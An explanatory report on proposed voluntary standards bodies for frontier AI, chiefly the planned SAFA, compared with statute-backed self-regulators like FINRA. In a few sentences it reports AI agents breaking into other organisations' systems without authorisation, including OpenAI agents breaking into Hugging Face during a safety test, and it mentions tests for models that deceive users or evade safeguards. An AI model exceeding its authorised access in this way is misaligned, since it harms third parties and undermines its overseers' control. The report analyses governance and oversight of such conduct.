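# Voluntary standards bodies for frontier AI: what they can enforce, and what only a statute can

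## Standards, self-regulation and statute

Voluntary standards bodies for frontier AI are organisations through which the companies that train the most capable AI models agree on common rules for testing, securing and releasing them. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). No US federal law binds the developers of such models, though some states and the European Union have passed their own laws. An industry body may therefore end up doing work that legislatures and public agencies do in other hazardous industries. How much of that work it can do depends on which powers companies can create by agreement and which only a law can create.

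A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The frontier moves as models improve, so any rule for frontier developers has to define where it lies. *Our mission*, a page by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that four developers founded in 2023, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, companies made commitments that cover models matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced ones (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy texts). A model that trails the current leader but outperforms every model widely deployed for at least a year meets the Forum's definition but is arguably not covered by the Seoul commitments.

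A standards body writes shared technical or management rules, but it need not have any power to enforce them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, publishes a framework for managing AI risk that companies may adopt or ignore. A self-regulatory organisation is run by its industry, and it both writes rules for its members and disciplines those who break them. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies have taken FINRA as the model for their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that they plan to run it without government oversight, and that they have not set out its enforcement powers.

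A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It applies to everyone who fits its terms, including those who opposed it. An industry body has statutory backing, as FINRA does, when a statute requires firms to join or obey it and a public agency to oversee it.

### What "voluntary" can mean

"Voluntary" can mean that nobody has to join an arrangement, that members may leave when they like, or that breaking its rules carries no penalty. An arrangement can have one of these freedoms without the others. No football club has to enter a league, but a club that has entered can lose points for breaking the rules. Most brokerage firms must belong to FINRA, an industry body, because federal law requires membership for firms that deal with the public.

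Existing AI arrangements also vary, though less. The Seoul commitments are entirely voluntary, because companies chose to sign, can stop complying, and face no penalty under the text if they do. Joining the Frontier Model Forum is also voluntary, but leaving is a little harder, because members must commit to supporting it financially for at least three years, according to the Forum's *Membership*.

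Critics of voluntary commitments usually object that there is no penalty for breaking them. TechRadar's *AI companies voluntarily commit to better safety and transparency* criticized the 2023 White House pledges for including no real consequences for violations. A company that breaks a pledge may still be liable under general law. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and a false public promise may be one. But that power comes from a statute and does not depend on what the companies agree among themselves.

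Members' freedom to leave a voluntary standards body probably deserves more attention than it gets. The body can announce heavy fines, but a member that can resign before paying will weigh the fine against the value of its membership.

### The five steps of enforcement

Enforcing a rule involves five tasks: deciding whom it binds, setting it, detecting breaches, ruling on them, and imposing sanctions. A large fine deters nobody if no one can detect the breach, and detection cannot lead to a sanction unless someone has the authority to rule that a breach occurred.

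Suppose a developer has promised to let outside experts test each major model before release for how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. A competitor launches first. The experts need six more weeks, but the developer releases its model before they finish.

It is unclear whether the commitments that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023 cover a given new model. OpenAI's republished text, *Moving AI governance forward*, applies the model-specific commitments only to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every leading model since then is covered. If it means the day of release, only a model that surpasses all others is covered, and a developer that had merely caught up with its competitor could say the commitments did not apply. The September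 2023 version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compares a new model with the company's own best, though the developer still makes the comparison itself. This version covers a new best model from a company behind the field, but not a cheaper model slightly weaker than the same company's flagship, whatever that model can do in a laboratory.

The rule is also loose. The companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and to draw on independent experts for major releases. The text sets no minimum hours or pass mark, and it does not require a company to wait for a particular expert to finish. Our developer could point to two days of work by its own staff and one consultant as evidence of compliance.

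The breach comes to light only if someone happens to notice it. The companies also promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had run, so a careful reader might notice that one was missing. Beyond that, outsiders depend on leaks and journalists. In a similar case in Britain, four major developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had yet to give the government's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Computer Weekly recounted this in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) and asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough. The ministry replied that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

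Nobody has the job of ruling on our developer's conduct, so the dispute goes unresolved. Critics call the release a broken promise, and the company says it followed a reasonable reading of the text. The only sanctions are bad press, wary customers and irritated lawmakers. These have some force against a company that sells to hospitals and banks, but less against one whose users care mainly about price.

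If a legislature writes the same test into a statute, the law applies to any developer that meets its threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, whether or not the developer has signed up to the test. The legislature, or an agency acting under the law, specifies what the test must cover, who may carry it out and what the developer must file before release. Failure to file is then itself evidence of a violation. The agency can demand documents, and the law can protect employees who report what happened. The agency decides whether the developer broke the rule, and the developer can contest the decision in court. A violation can lead to a fine or a court order to withdraw the model, and executives who defy a court order risk punishment for contempt. The developer cannot resign from these obligations and can escape them only by stopping the activity that the law covers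 or by leaving the jurisdiction.

Many statutes have enforcement steps that are weak or missing. A legislature can require companies to publish a safety policy without giving anyone the right to check compliance, or set a fine too small to matter to a large company. An agency without technical staff will detect very little. Meanwhile, companies can sign contracts that let an industry body inspect them, hold hearings and impose penalties. It is therefore more useful to compare a particular body with a particular law, one enforcement step at a time, than to ask whether voluntary rules "work".

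### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The Biden administration announced the White House commitments on 21 July 2023. Seven companies signed up, according to the fact sheet preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments. Besides red-teaming and public reports, they promised to share information about dangerous capabilities, protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who steals them run it), reward outsiders who report flaws, and develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. They also made two broader promises, to research societal risks such as discrimination and to develop AI systems that help with problems like cancer and climate change.

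The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September 2023. The administration called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It promised an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. Congress has still not passed a law to replace the pledges.

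One of the July commitments was to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) lists its aims as identifying best practices, supporting safety research and passing information between companies and governments. Amazon and Meta joined later. To join, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and show that it has review processes that could delay or suspend a release. These are conditions for admission, and neither the founding announcement nor the membership criteria provide for inspecting or fining members. Member fees fund the Forum, and members' representatives sit on its board.

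*FMF Information Sharing* describes the Frontier Model Forum's most concrete product so far, an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In the terms used above, the Forum acts as a standards body and a clearing house for warnings, but it is not a self-regulatory organisation because it does not discipline anyone.

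The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 had a wider membership and were more demanding. The British and South Korean governments obtained them from sixteen companies, including xAI, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Other organisations had joined by February 2025. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Each company also agreed to explain how it would keep risks below its thresholds, and committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep them there.

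That last promise is the strongest in any of these texts, but the companies kept a good deal of control over when it would apply. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate, and assesses whether a model has crossed them. The companies can change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public are involved in checking whether they follow their frameworks, so a company with no outside involvement could keep the commitment by saying so. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the agreement in the same government press release, but said that it would obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures.

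Some frameworks predate Seoul. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). In their original form, these frameworks leave all enforcement to the company itself, which decides which of its models the policy covers, writes the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and chooses how to respond. Companies have varied in how far they have kept to their frameworks and to the earlier pledges.

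Laws have since begun to apply to these documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its safety practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The company says its Preparedness Framework also includes practices the law does not require, and these still depend on the company's voluntary commitment.

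### Why the question became urgent in 2026

During 2026 developers disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves) had accessed other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. Chief executives who had been racing each other to release models began asking for a slower pace. On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that his company would slow down, and he called for national and international standards for frontier AI, as Stan reported.

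OpenAI had by then asked for binding rules as well. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted Congress to regulate the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems. He also wanted developers to be required to notify any organisation whose security controls a model circumvented during development or testing, if the model then gained material access to protected systems or data. He said industry standards would complement such a law, and companies could start building them at once, with or without the government.

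The national and international arrangements that followed were also voluntary. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September and have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). On 9 November, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined a French-led call for independent evaluations and better incident reporting. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable for carrying out the call and no sanctions for ignoring it, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted.

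## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a standards body

The plan for SAFA grew out of a proposal that gave the US government a much larger role. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay calling on the United States to establish a standards body for frontier AI. He suggested either a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation. He based the proposal on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. The industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would have to attract scarce specialists and buy enough computing power to test models on a large scale.

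Under the proposal, the body would first choose benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and set a threshold score. Any model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it was developed, and weaker models from start-ups or universities would be exempt. This approach would cover capable models that were cheap to train, which a threshold based on computing power can miss. But no one would know whether the rules apply to a model until it had been tested.

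The developer would then share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives its users or tries to get round its safeguards. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis suggested revising the tests about once a quarter.

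All of this would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

In the voluntary stage, a developer could hand over its model two days before launch and still comply, because "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum. The mandatory stage requires a law, or an agency acting under one, because an industry body has no power to bar a company that ignores it from the American market.

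The government had just used such a power. In June it froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". He had already spent months privately briefing the administration, other laboratories and European officials. He wanted the body to have a board with an independent majority and to be operating before the end of the year.

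Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea, Fortune (2026) reported. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also praised it, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). But AI executives had not all agreed on who should be in charge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

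### How the federal version stalled

The White House worked on at least three executive orders on AI in 2026. It shelved the first in May. That order would have created some oversight of powerful models but no licensing, and Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had persuaded officials to drop it. President Trump signed another on 2 June. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), it dealt mainly with cybersecurity and gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced AI. The order that bears on SAFA is a separate draft, which Trump never signed, that would have set up a public-private body to oversee frontier developers.

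Nearly everything known about the failure of that draft comes from unnamed sources. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog* relays a Politico report that officials presented a FINRA-style plan in mid-August to Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump called Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the plan on the call. Another person, who had been briefed on the conversation, said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to reverse course and only urged him to appoint people who shared the president's preference for light regulation.

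His published views fit the first account better. In an essay that August, he argued that a policy that delayed a new model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" in the contest with China. Hassabis's review could take about that long.

Musk and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also raised objections with Trump, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump*. The three men spoke to the president separately, and their main complaint was that the body would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Huang said much the same in public as he reportedly did in private, telling a conference audience that "we don't need new regulations". Musk's position is less clear. He praised Hassabis's proposal in July, reportedly lobbied against the resulting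 body, and in September wrote "Dario is right" when Amodei called for slower AI development.

The Information, a technology news outlet, gave a slightly different account on 24 September. 李 summarises it in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, writing that the draft order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, with no mention of Musk. Stan, summarising the same report, writes that the order failed because it lacked support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, since the Journal's sources said that officials had told AI executives how hard it was to reach an agreement while chief executives kept calling the president to object.

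李 reports, citing the same unnamed sources, that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part. The companies had asked for a federal overseer, so if the report is right, the lack of one in the present plan was partly the government's choice. According to Ashley Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026), Zuckerberg helped to shape the White House accord of 29 September.

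### Going ahead without the government

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* dates the three companies' talks to some time before 12 September, when Amodei published his essay calling on companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Hadas Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that CNN's sources traced the talks to Hassabis's July essay. Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on X the day it appeared and linked to his own proposal, which he now described as one for an "industry-wide standards body".

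OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported. The name, the timetable and the list of functions come from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on people familiar with the matter. They said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Those sources said a working group was considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an investor. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Paul Christiano, who sits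 on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models by agreement with developers.

The list is tentative. 李 notes that the companies had not contacted everyone on it, and that the sources could not say whether all the candidates were still under consideration. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says that the companies had approached at least Krishnan and Prabhakar. Either would give SAFA a leader whom officials in Washington know, but independence from the companies depends on who appoints the board, who can dismiss the chief executive and who controls the budget. None of this is in the reports.

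### What SAFA is supposed to do

Under the reported plan, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out what developers must do to keep the promises they have already made, and certify the organisations and individuals who audit developers.

SAFA's "support" for outside testing could mean publishing a common test procedure, paying for testers' computing time, or settling in advance how much access a developer must give them. Access would probably matter most, because testers who can only type questions into a finished product learn less than those who can switch off its safeguards or inspect its training records.

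Rules on incidents would need to define what counts as an incident, when it must be reported and to whom. A difficult case arose in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and code, during a safety test. A common rule would have to settle whether an accident during testing counts as an incident when the developer has released nothing, and whether the developer must warn the organisation that its model attacked. It would also remove a reason not to report, because a company that reports alone looks more dangerous than a rival that keeps quiet.

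The third job is to make the vague White House and Seoul pledges more specific, which SAFA could do by putting numbers on them. It could say, for instance, that testers must have four weeks with a model, or that all members must treat the same score on a test of biological knowledge as a warning sign. A developer could then no longer defend two days of testing as a reasonable reading of its promise.

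Auditors need certification because anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. The accord's signatories are due to hire theirs by the end of December, so they may well choose them before SAFA has decided who is qualified. Certification could also create a conflict of interest. If the developers fund SAFA and SAFA licenses the auditors, the auditors' licences depend on an organisation their clients pay for. A board with an independent majority, which Hassabis proposed in July, would reduce the problem.

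### What the companies have not settled

At the time of the September reports, the working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work. Some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models and want to add further tests to those it runs, 李 reports. Industry insiders also question its technical expertise, according to ETV Bharat. Nobody has said how the two bodies would divide the work. Who does the testing matters because a public agency that finds a dangerous ability can alert the rest of the government, while a result from SAFA may go no further than the developer unless the members agree otherwise in advance.

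It is also unclear how SAFA would relate to the Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies founded with Microsoft. The reports present SAFA as the stronger of the two, able to take part directly in testing and evaluation. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation. Microsoft's leaders welcomed Hassabis's proposal, but the company is not among those reported to be building SAFA.

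The largest open question is who can join SAFA and on what terms. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The sources expected the first round of evaluations to leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, but said SAFA's standards might apply to these developers later if their models became capable enough. Without a statute, however, a company that has not joined would have no duty to follow the standards, however capable its models. Meta would have to agree to them, and Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety in favour of leaving each company responsible for its own products.

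Excluding open-weight models, even temporarily, conflicts with the reasons for having a standards body. Hassabis told Axios in July that within 18 months dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could exist in open-source models beyond any government's control. A developer can withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for those of SAFA's founders. Including open-weight developers raises a different problem. Some people in the industry fear that the largest companies would write SAFA's standards and that these would become a barrier to entry because they would be costly for smaller companies to meet. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel".

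No report describes a penalty for a member that breaks the rules. Auditors are the only people SAFA could clearly punish under the reported plan, since an organisation that grants a certificate can normally withdraw it. The second stage of Hassabis's July version would have excluded developers from the US market as a sanction, but the companies lost that option when they lost the federal partner.

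### Proposals for common limits on capability

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and stay below them until researchers reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, according to Asianet Newsable. The rule would apply before a model was finished. Pachocki thinks AI could be driving advances in the methods used to train AI as early as 2027. Altman endorsed the proposal and said he hoped the field could agree on common limits.

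Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ).

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores indicate better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

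Perplexity has practical advantages as a basis for a rule. Developers can track it throughout pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it tends to fall gradually, so they could see a limit approaching and stop. A test before release happens only after the model exists, when its developer may already be using it internally.

The companies would still need to standardise how they measure perplexity. They divide text into tokens differently, and a model that works with longer tokens has to predict more text at each step, so its perplexity can be higher even if it predicts the whole passage equally well. Scoring models per character of text would correct for this. The companies would also have to use the same passages and keep them out of their training data, since a model that has memorised a passage predicts it almost perfectly. Perplexity also misses much of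 what a model learns after pretraining, when developers train it to reason at length or to operate software. Pachocki's proposal allows for this, at least in principle, by combining perplexity with "other measurements".

A limit on training is harder to enforce than a rule about release because outsiders can't see a training run as they can a product launch. Someone would need continuing access inside each developer. Anthropic has moved towards this by promising outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Someone would also have to decide when researchers had reached the milestone that lifts the limit, and every developer waiting to train a larger model would have a stake in that decision. SAFA would be an obvious candidate for both tasks, but the reported plan doesn't assign it either one.

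Support for common limits is narrower than support for safety in general. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, warned in the same week that people might be unable to control AI that improves itself without constraint. He called for urgent progress in safety, alignment and security, but the report of his post mentions no agreement between companies. Google did not sign November's French-led call, though SAFA's other two founders did, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards.

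SAFA appeared to still be a plan in early December 2026, with no confirmed launch. The companies' reported timetable runs to early 2027, but Hassabis hoped for a working body before the end of 2026, which was only weeks away.

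## How a statute gives an industry body its power: FINRA and NERC

FINRA, the model for SAFA, is a private non-profit company incorporated in Delaware. The government neither funds it nor chooses its leaders. But FINRA can end a broker's career because Congress requires firms to join it and gave a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), authority over it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the rules for the high-voltage power grid, is a more direct test of what a statute adds because it operated for 37 years without one.

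### How membership became compulsory

American brokers regulated themselves long before the federal government regulated them. The New York Stock Exchange grew out of a private agreement among brokers in 1792, and Congress began regulating the industry only in 1933, according to the appeals court opinion in *Smith v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission*, published on FindLaw. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted the industry to do most of the policing while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door".

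The Maloney Act of 1938 put this idea into law by adding section 15A to the Securities Exchange Act. The section allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC, write rules and discipline their members. The only such association that has ever existed is the National Association of Securities Dealers, which formed in 1939 and became FINRA in 2007 when it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm.

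Membership was voluntary at first, but the Act let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out would struggle to compete. Some firms stayed out anyway, and from the 1960s the SEC supervised them directly. In 1983 Congress ended this arrangement by making membership compulsory. Section 15(b)(8) of the Exchange Act now prohibits a registered broker or dealer from trading securities unless it belongs to a registered association or trades only on an exchange of which it is a member.

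### FINRA and the five steps

The statute determines who is bound by FINRA's rules. Firms must join FINRA, and individuals who want to sell securities must work for or otherwise associate with a member. FINRA had 639,723 registered representatives at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* (2026).

FINRA writes its own rules, but section 19 of the Exchange Act requires it to file each change with the SEC. Some administrative changes take effect on filing. For other changes, the SEC publishes the proposal for comment and then has 45 days, which it can extend to 90, to approve it, reject it or open a longer review. The SEC can also add to, delete from or cancel any FINRA rule on its own initiative. A rule that completes this process has legal force, and the Act requires FINRA to enforce both its own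 rules and federal securities law.

FINRA detects breaches by examining firms, monitoring trading and following up complaints. In 2024 it processed an average of 716 billion market events a day and received 11,908 complaints directly from investors, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. FINRA has no general subpoena power, but its Rule 8210 requires members and their staff to hand over documents and answer questions, and it can bar anyone who refuses.

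A panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, hears contested cases. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. A firm or broker who loses there can go to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court. The SEC can reduce or cancel a sanction on appeal, but it cannot increase one.

FINRA can fine, suspend, expel or bar brokers, and it can order restitution to customers. But it cannot go to federal court to make anyone comply. If a broker ignores a sanction, FINRA has to rely on the SEC, which can go to court.

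### The case of Eric Smith

Eric Smith founded a financial company in Michigan in 1998 and owned most of it. One of its subsidiaries was a brokerage that belonged to FINRA. Smith never registered with FINRA himself, reasoning that he did not need to as long as he stayed out of the brokerage's daily business. Between 2010 and 2015 he became increasingly involved, managing three bond offerings and telling the brokerage's staff to sell the bonds using documents he had written. The last set of these documents contained false or misleading statements about the company's finances, and four investors invested $130,000.

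A routine FINRA examination and complaints from investors revealed this. FINRA's enforcement staff filed a complaint in August 2017. In January 2019, FINRA's *Extended Hearing Panel Decision* (2019) barred Smith from the industry, suspended the brokerage for a year, fined it $120,000 and ordered both to repay the $130,000 with interest. On internal appeal, FINRA (2020) left the bar in place. In his appeal to the SEC, Smith (2021) argued that FINRA had abused its authority by disciplining a man who had never joined it, registered with it or sought a licence from it. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Eric S. Smith* (2024) upheld the findings and the sanctions.

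Before the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Smith did not dispute the fraud but argued again that a private body could not punish a non-member. The court rejected this argument in 2026. It ruled that FINRA could discipline Smith whether or not he had consented, because the Exchange Act gives FINRA power over "persons associated with" its members, and the Act defines them to include anyone who directly or indirectly controls a member.

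Smith also argued that he was entitled to a jury, which troubled the judges more. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court had held that people whom the SEC accuses of fraud are entitled to a jury if the agency seeks a fine, and Smith said the same should apply to him. The court could not decide the point because he had not raised it before the SEC. But the majority said he "may well have been entitled" to a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). In separate opinions, one judge asked whether Congress can make brokers give up jury trials as a condition of doing business, and another thought the court should not have discussed the issue. In July, the court refused to rehear the case (Bantz, 2026, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*).

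The case concerned a handful of bond sales that had ended by 2015. The SEC issued its decision seven years after FINRA filed its complaint, and the court ruled more than a year after that.

### How often FINRA punishes

FINRA's own totals show a steady flow of discipline against individuals and very few expulsions of firms.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
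| Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Restitution ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |
| Individuals suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |

In 2025 FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines and $3.4 million in disgorgement (the surrender of profits from wrongdoing), according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions that year, 22% fewer than in 2024, but found that total sanctions, including restitution, rose 77% to $154 million, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. The firm worked from published case reports. It counted 552 actions for 2024, while FINRA counted 730, including cases it handled on behalf of stock exchanges, so the firm's 2025 count isn't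 directly comparable with FINRA's figures.

FINRA barred 182 people in 2024, about one in 3,500 registered representatives. That could mean that most brokers behave or that FINRA misses a lot of misconduct, and the totals don't show which. Still, FINRA uses its heaviest sanction against individuals several times a week.

A body that keeps the fines it collects has a reason to collect more. FINRA tries to limit this by setting its operating budget as if it will collect no fines. Its board or finance committee must separately approve any spending of fine money, which is allowed only for four listed purposes, such as better technology for examiners or education for investors.

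### Why a barred broker cannot just leave

A broker who resigns from FINRA to avoid punishment gains little. Under its by-laws, FINRA can still bring a complaint for two years after a registration ends, and longer in some circumstances. If FINRA bars the broker, no member firm may employ them. Doing securities business with the public requires FINRA registration, and there is no rival association to join. Setting up an unregistered brokerage would break federal law, and the SEC could sue or refer the case to prosecutors.

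The bar closes off the occupation that FINRA regulates, but it doesn't cover every financial job. A barred broker may still be able to sell insurance if a state will license them.

A member that resigns from a purely voluntary body can keep selling the same product to the same customers without anyone's permission. It may owe money under a contract it signed, and its reputation may suffer.

### The constitutional limit

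Congress can give this kind of power to a private body only if a government agency stays in charge. Lawyers call this the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set hours, and in some districts wages, for everybody else. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a different coal law because the private boards that proposed minimum prices worked under a federal commission, which approved or changed their proposals.

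Courts can be strict about government oversight of private bodies. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that Congress had given a private horseracing authority too much power, because the Federal Trade Commission could not modify the authority's rules. Within six weeks, Congress gave the Commission the power to modify them.

FINRA's defenders say its power is constitutional because the SEC can change any of its rules or decisions. The most serious challenge to this view came from Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City. In 2019 FINRA charged Alpine with misusing customers' assets and imposing unreasonable fees. In March 2022 a hearing panel ordered the firm to stop these practices and pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine sued FINRA that October. In April 2023 FINRA accused the firm of violating the order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track proceeding to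 expel it, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

Under the fast-track procedure, the expulsion could take effect before the SEC had reviewed it. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that this was probably unconstitutional. A brokerage that can't trade may go out of business before the SEC reviews its appeal, so in practice FINRA would have had the final decision on who could take part in the industry. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the merits or the time to seek review had run out. Stradley Ronon, a law firm, described the holding as relatively narrow because it concerned only expedited expulsions. Judge Justin Walker would have gone further, arguing that FINRA's enforcement breaches the doctrine because FINRA acts without any initial approval from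 the SEC.

FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews an expedited expulsion before it takes effect. InvestmentNews' *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities* (2025) reported that in March 2025 FINRA's internal appeal council upheld Alpine's expulsion in the original case but suspended it until the SEC could review it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal from the D.C. Circuit ruling. The Trump administration had opposed the appeal without defending FINRA's structure, arguing only that the case was at too early a stage, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

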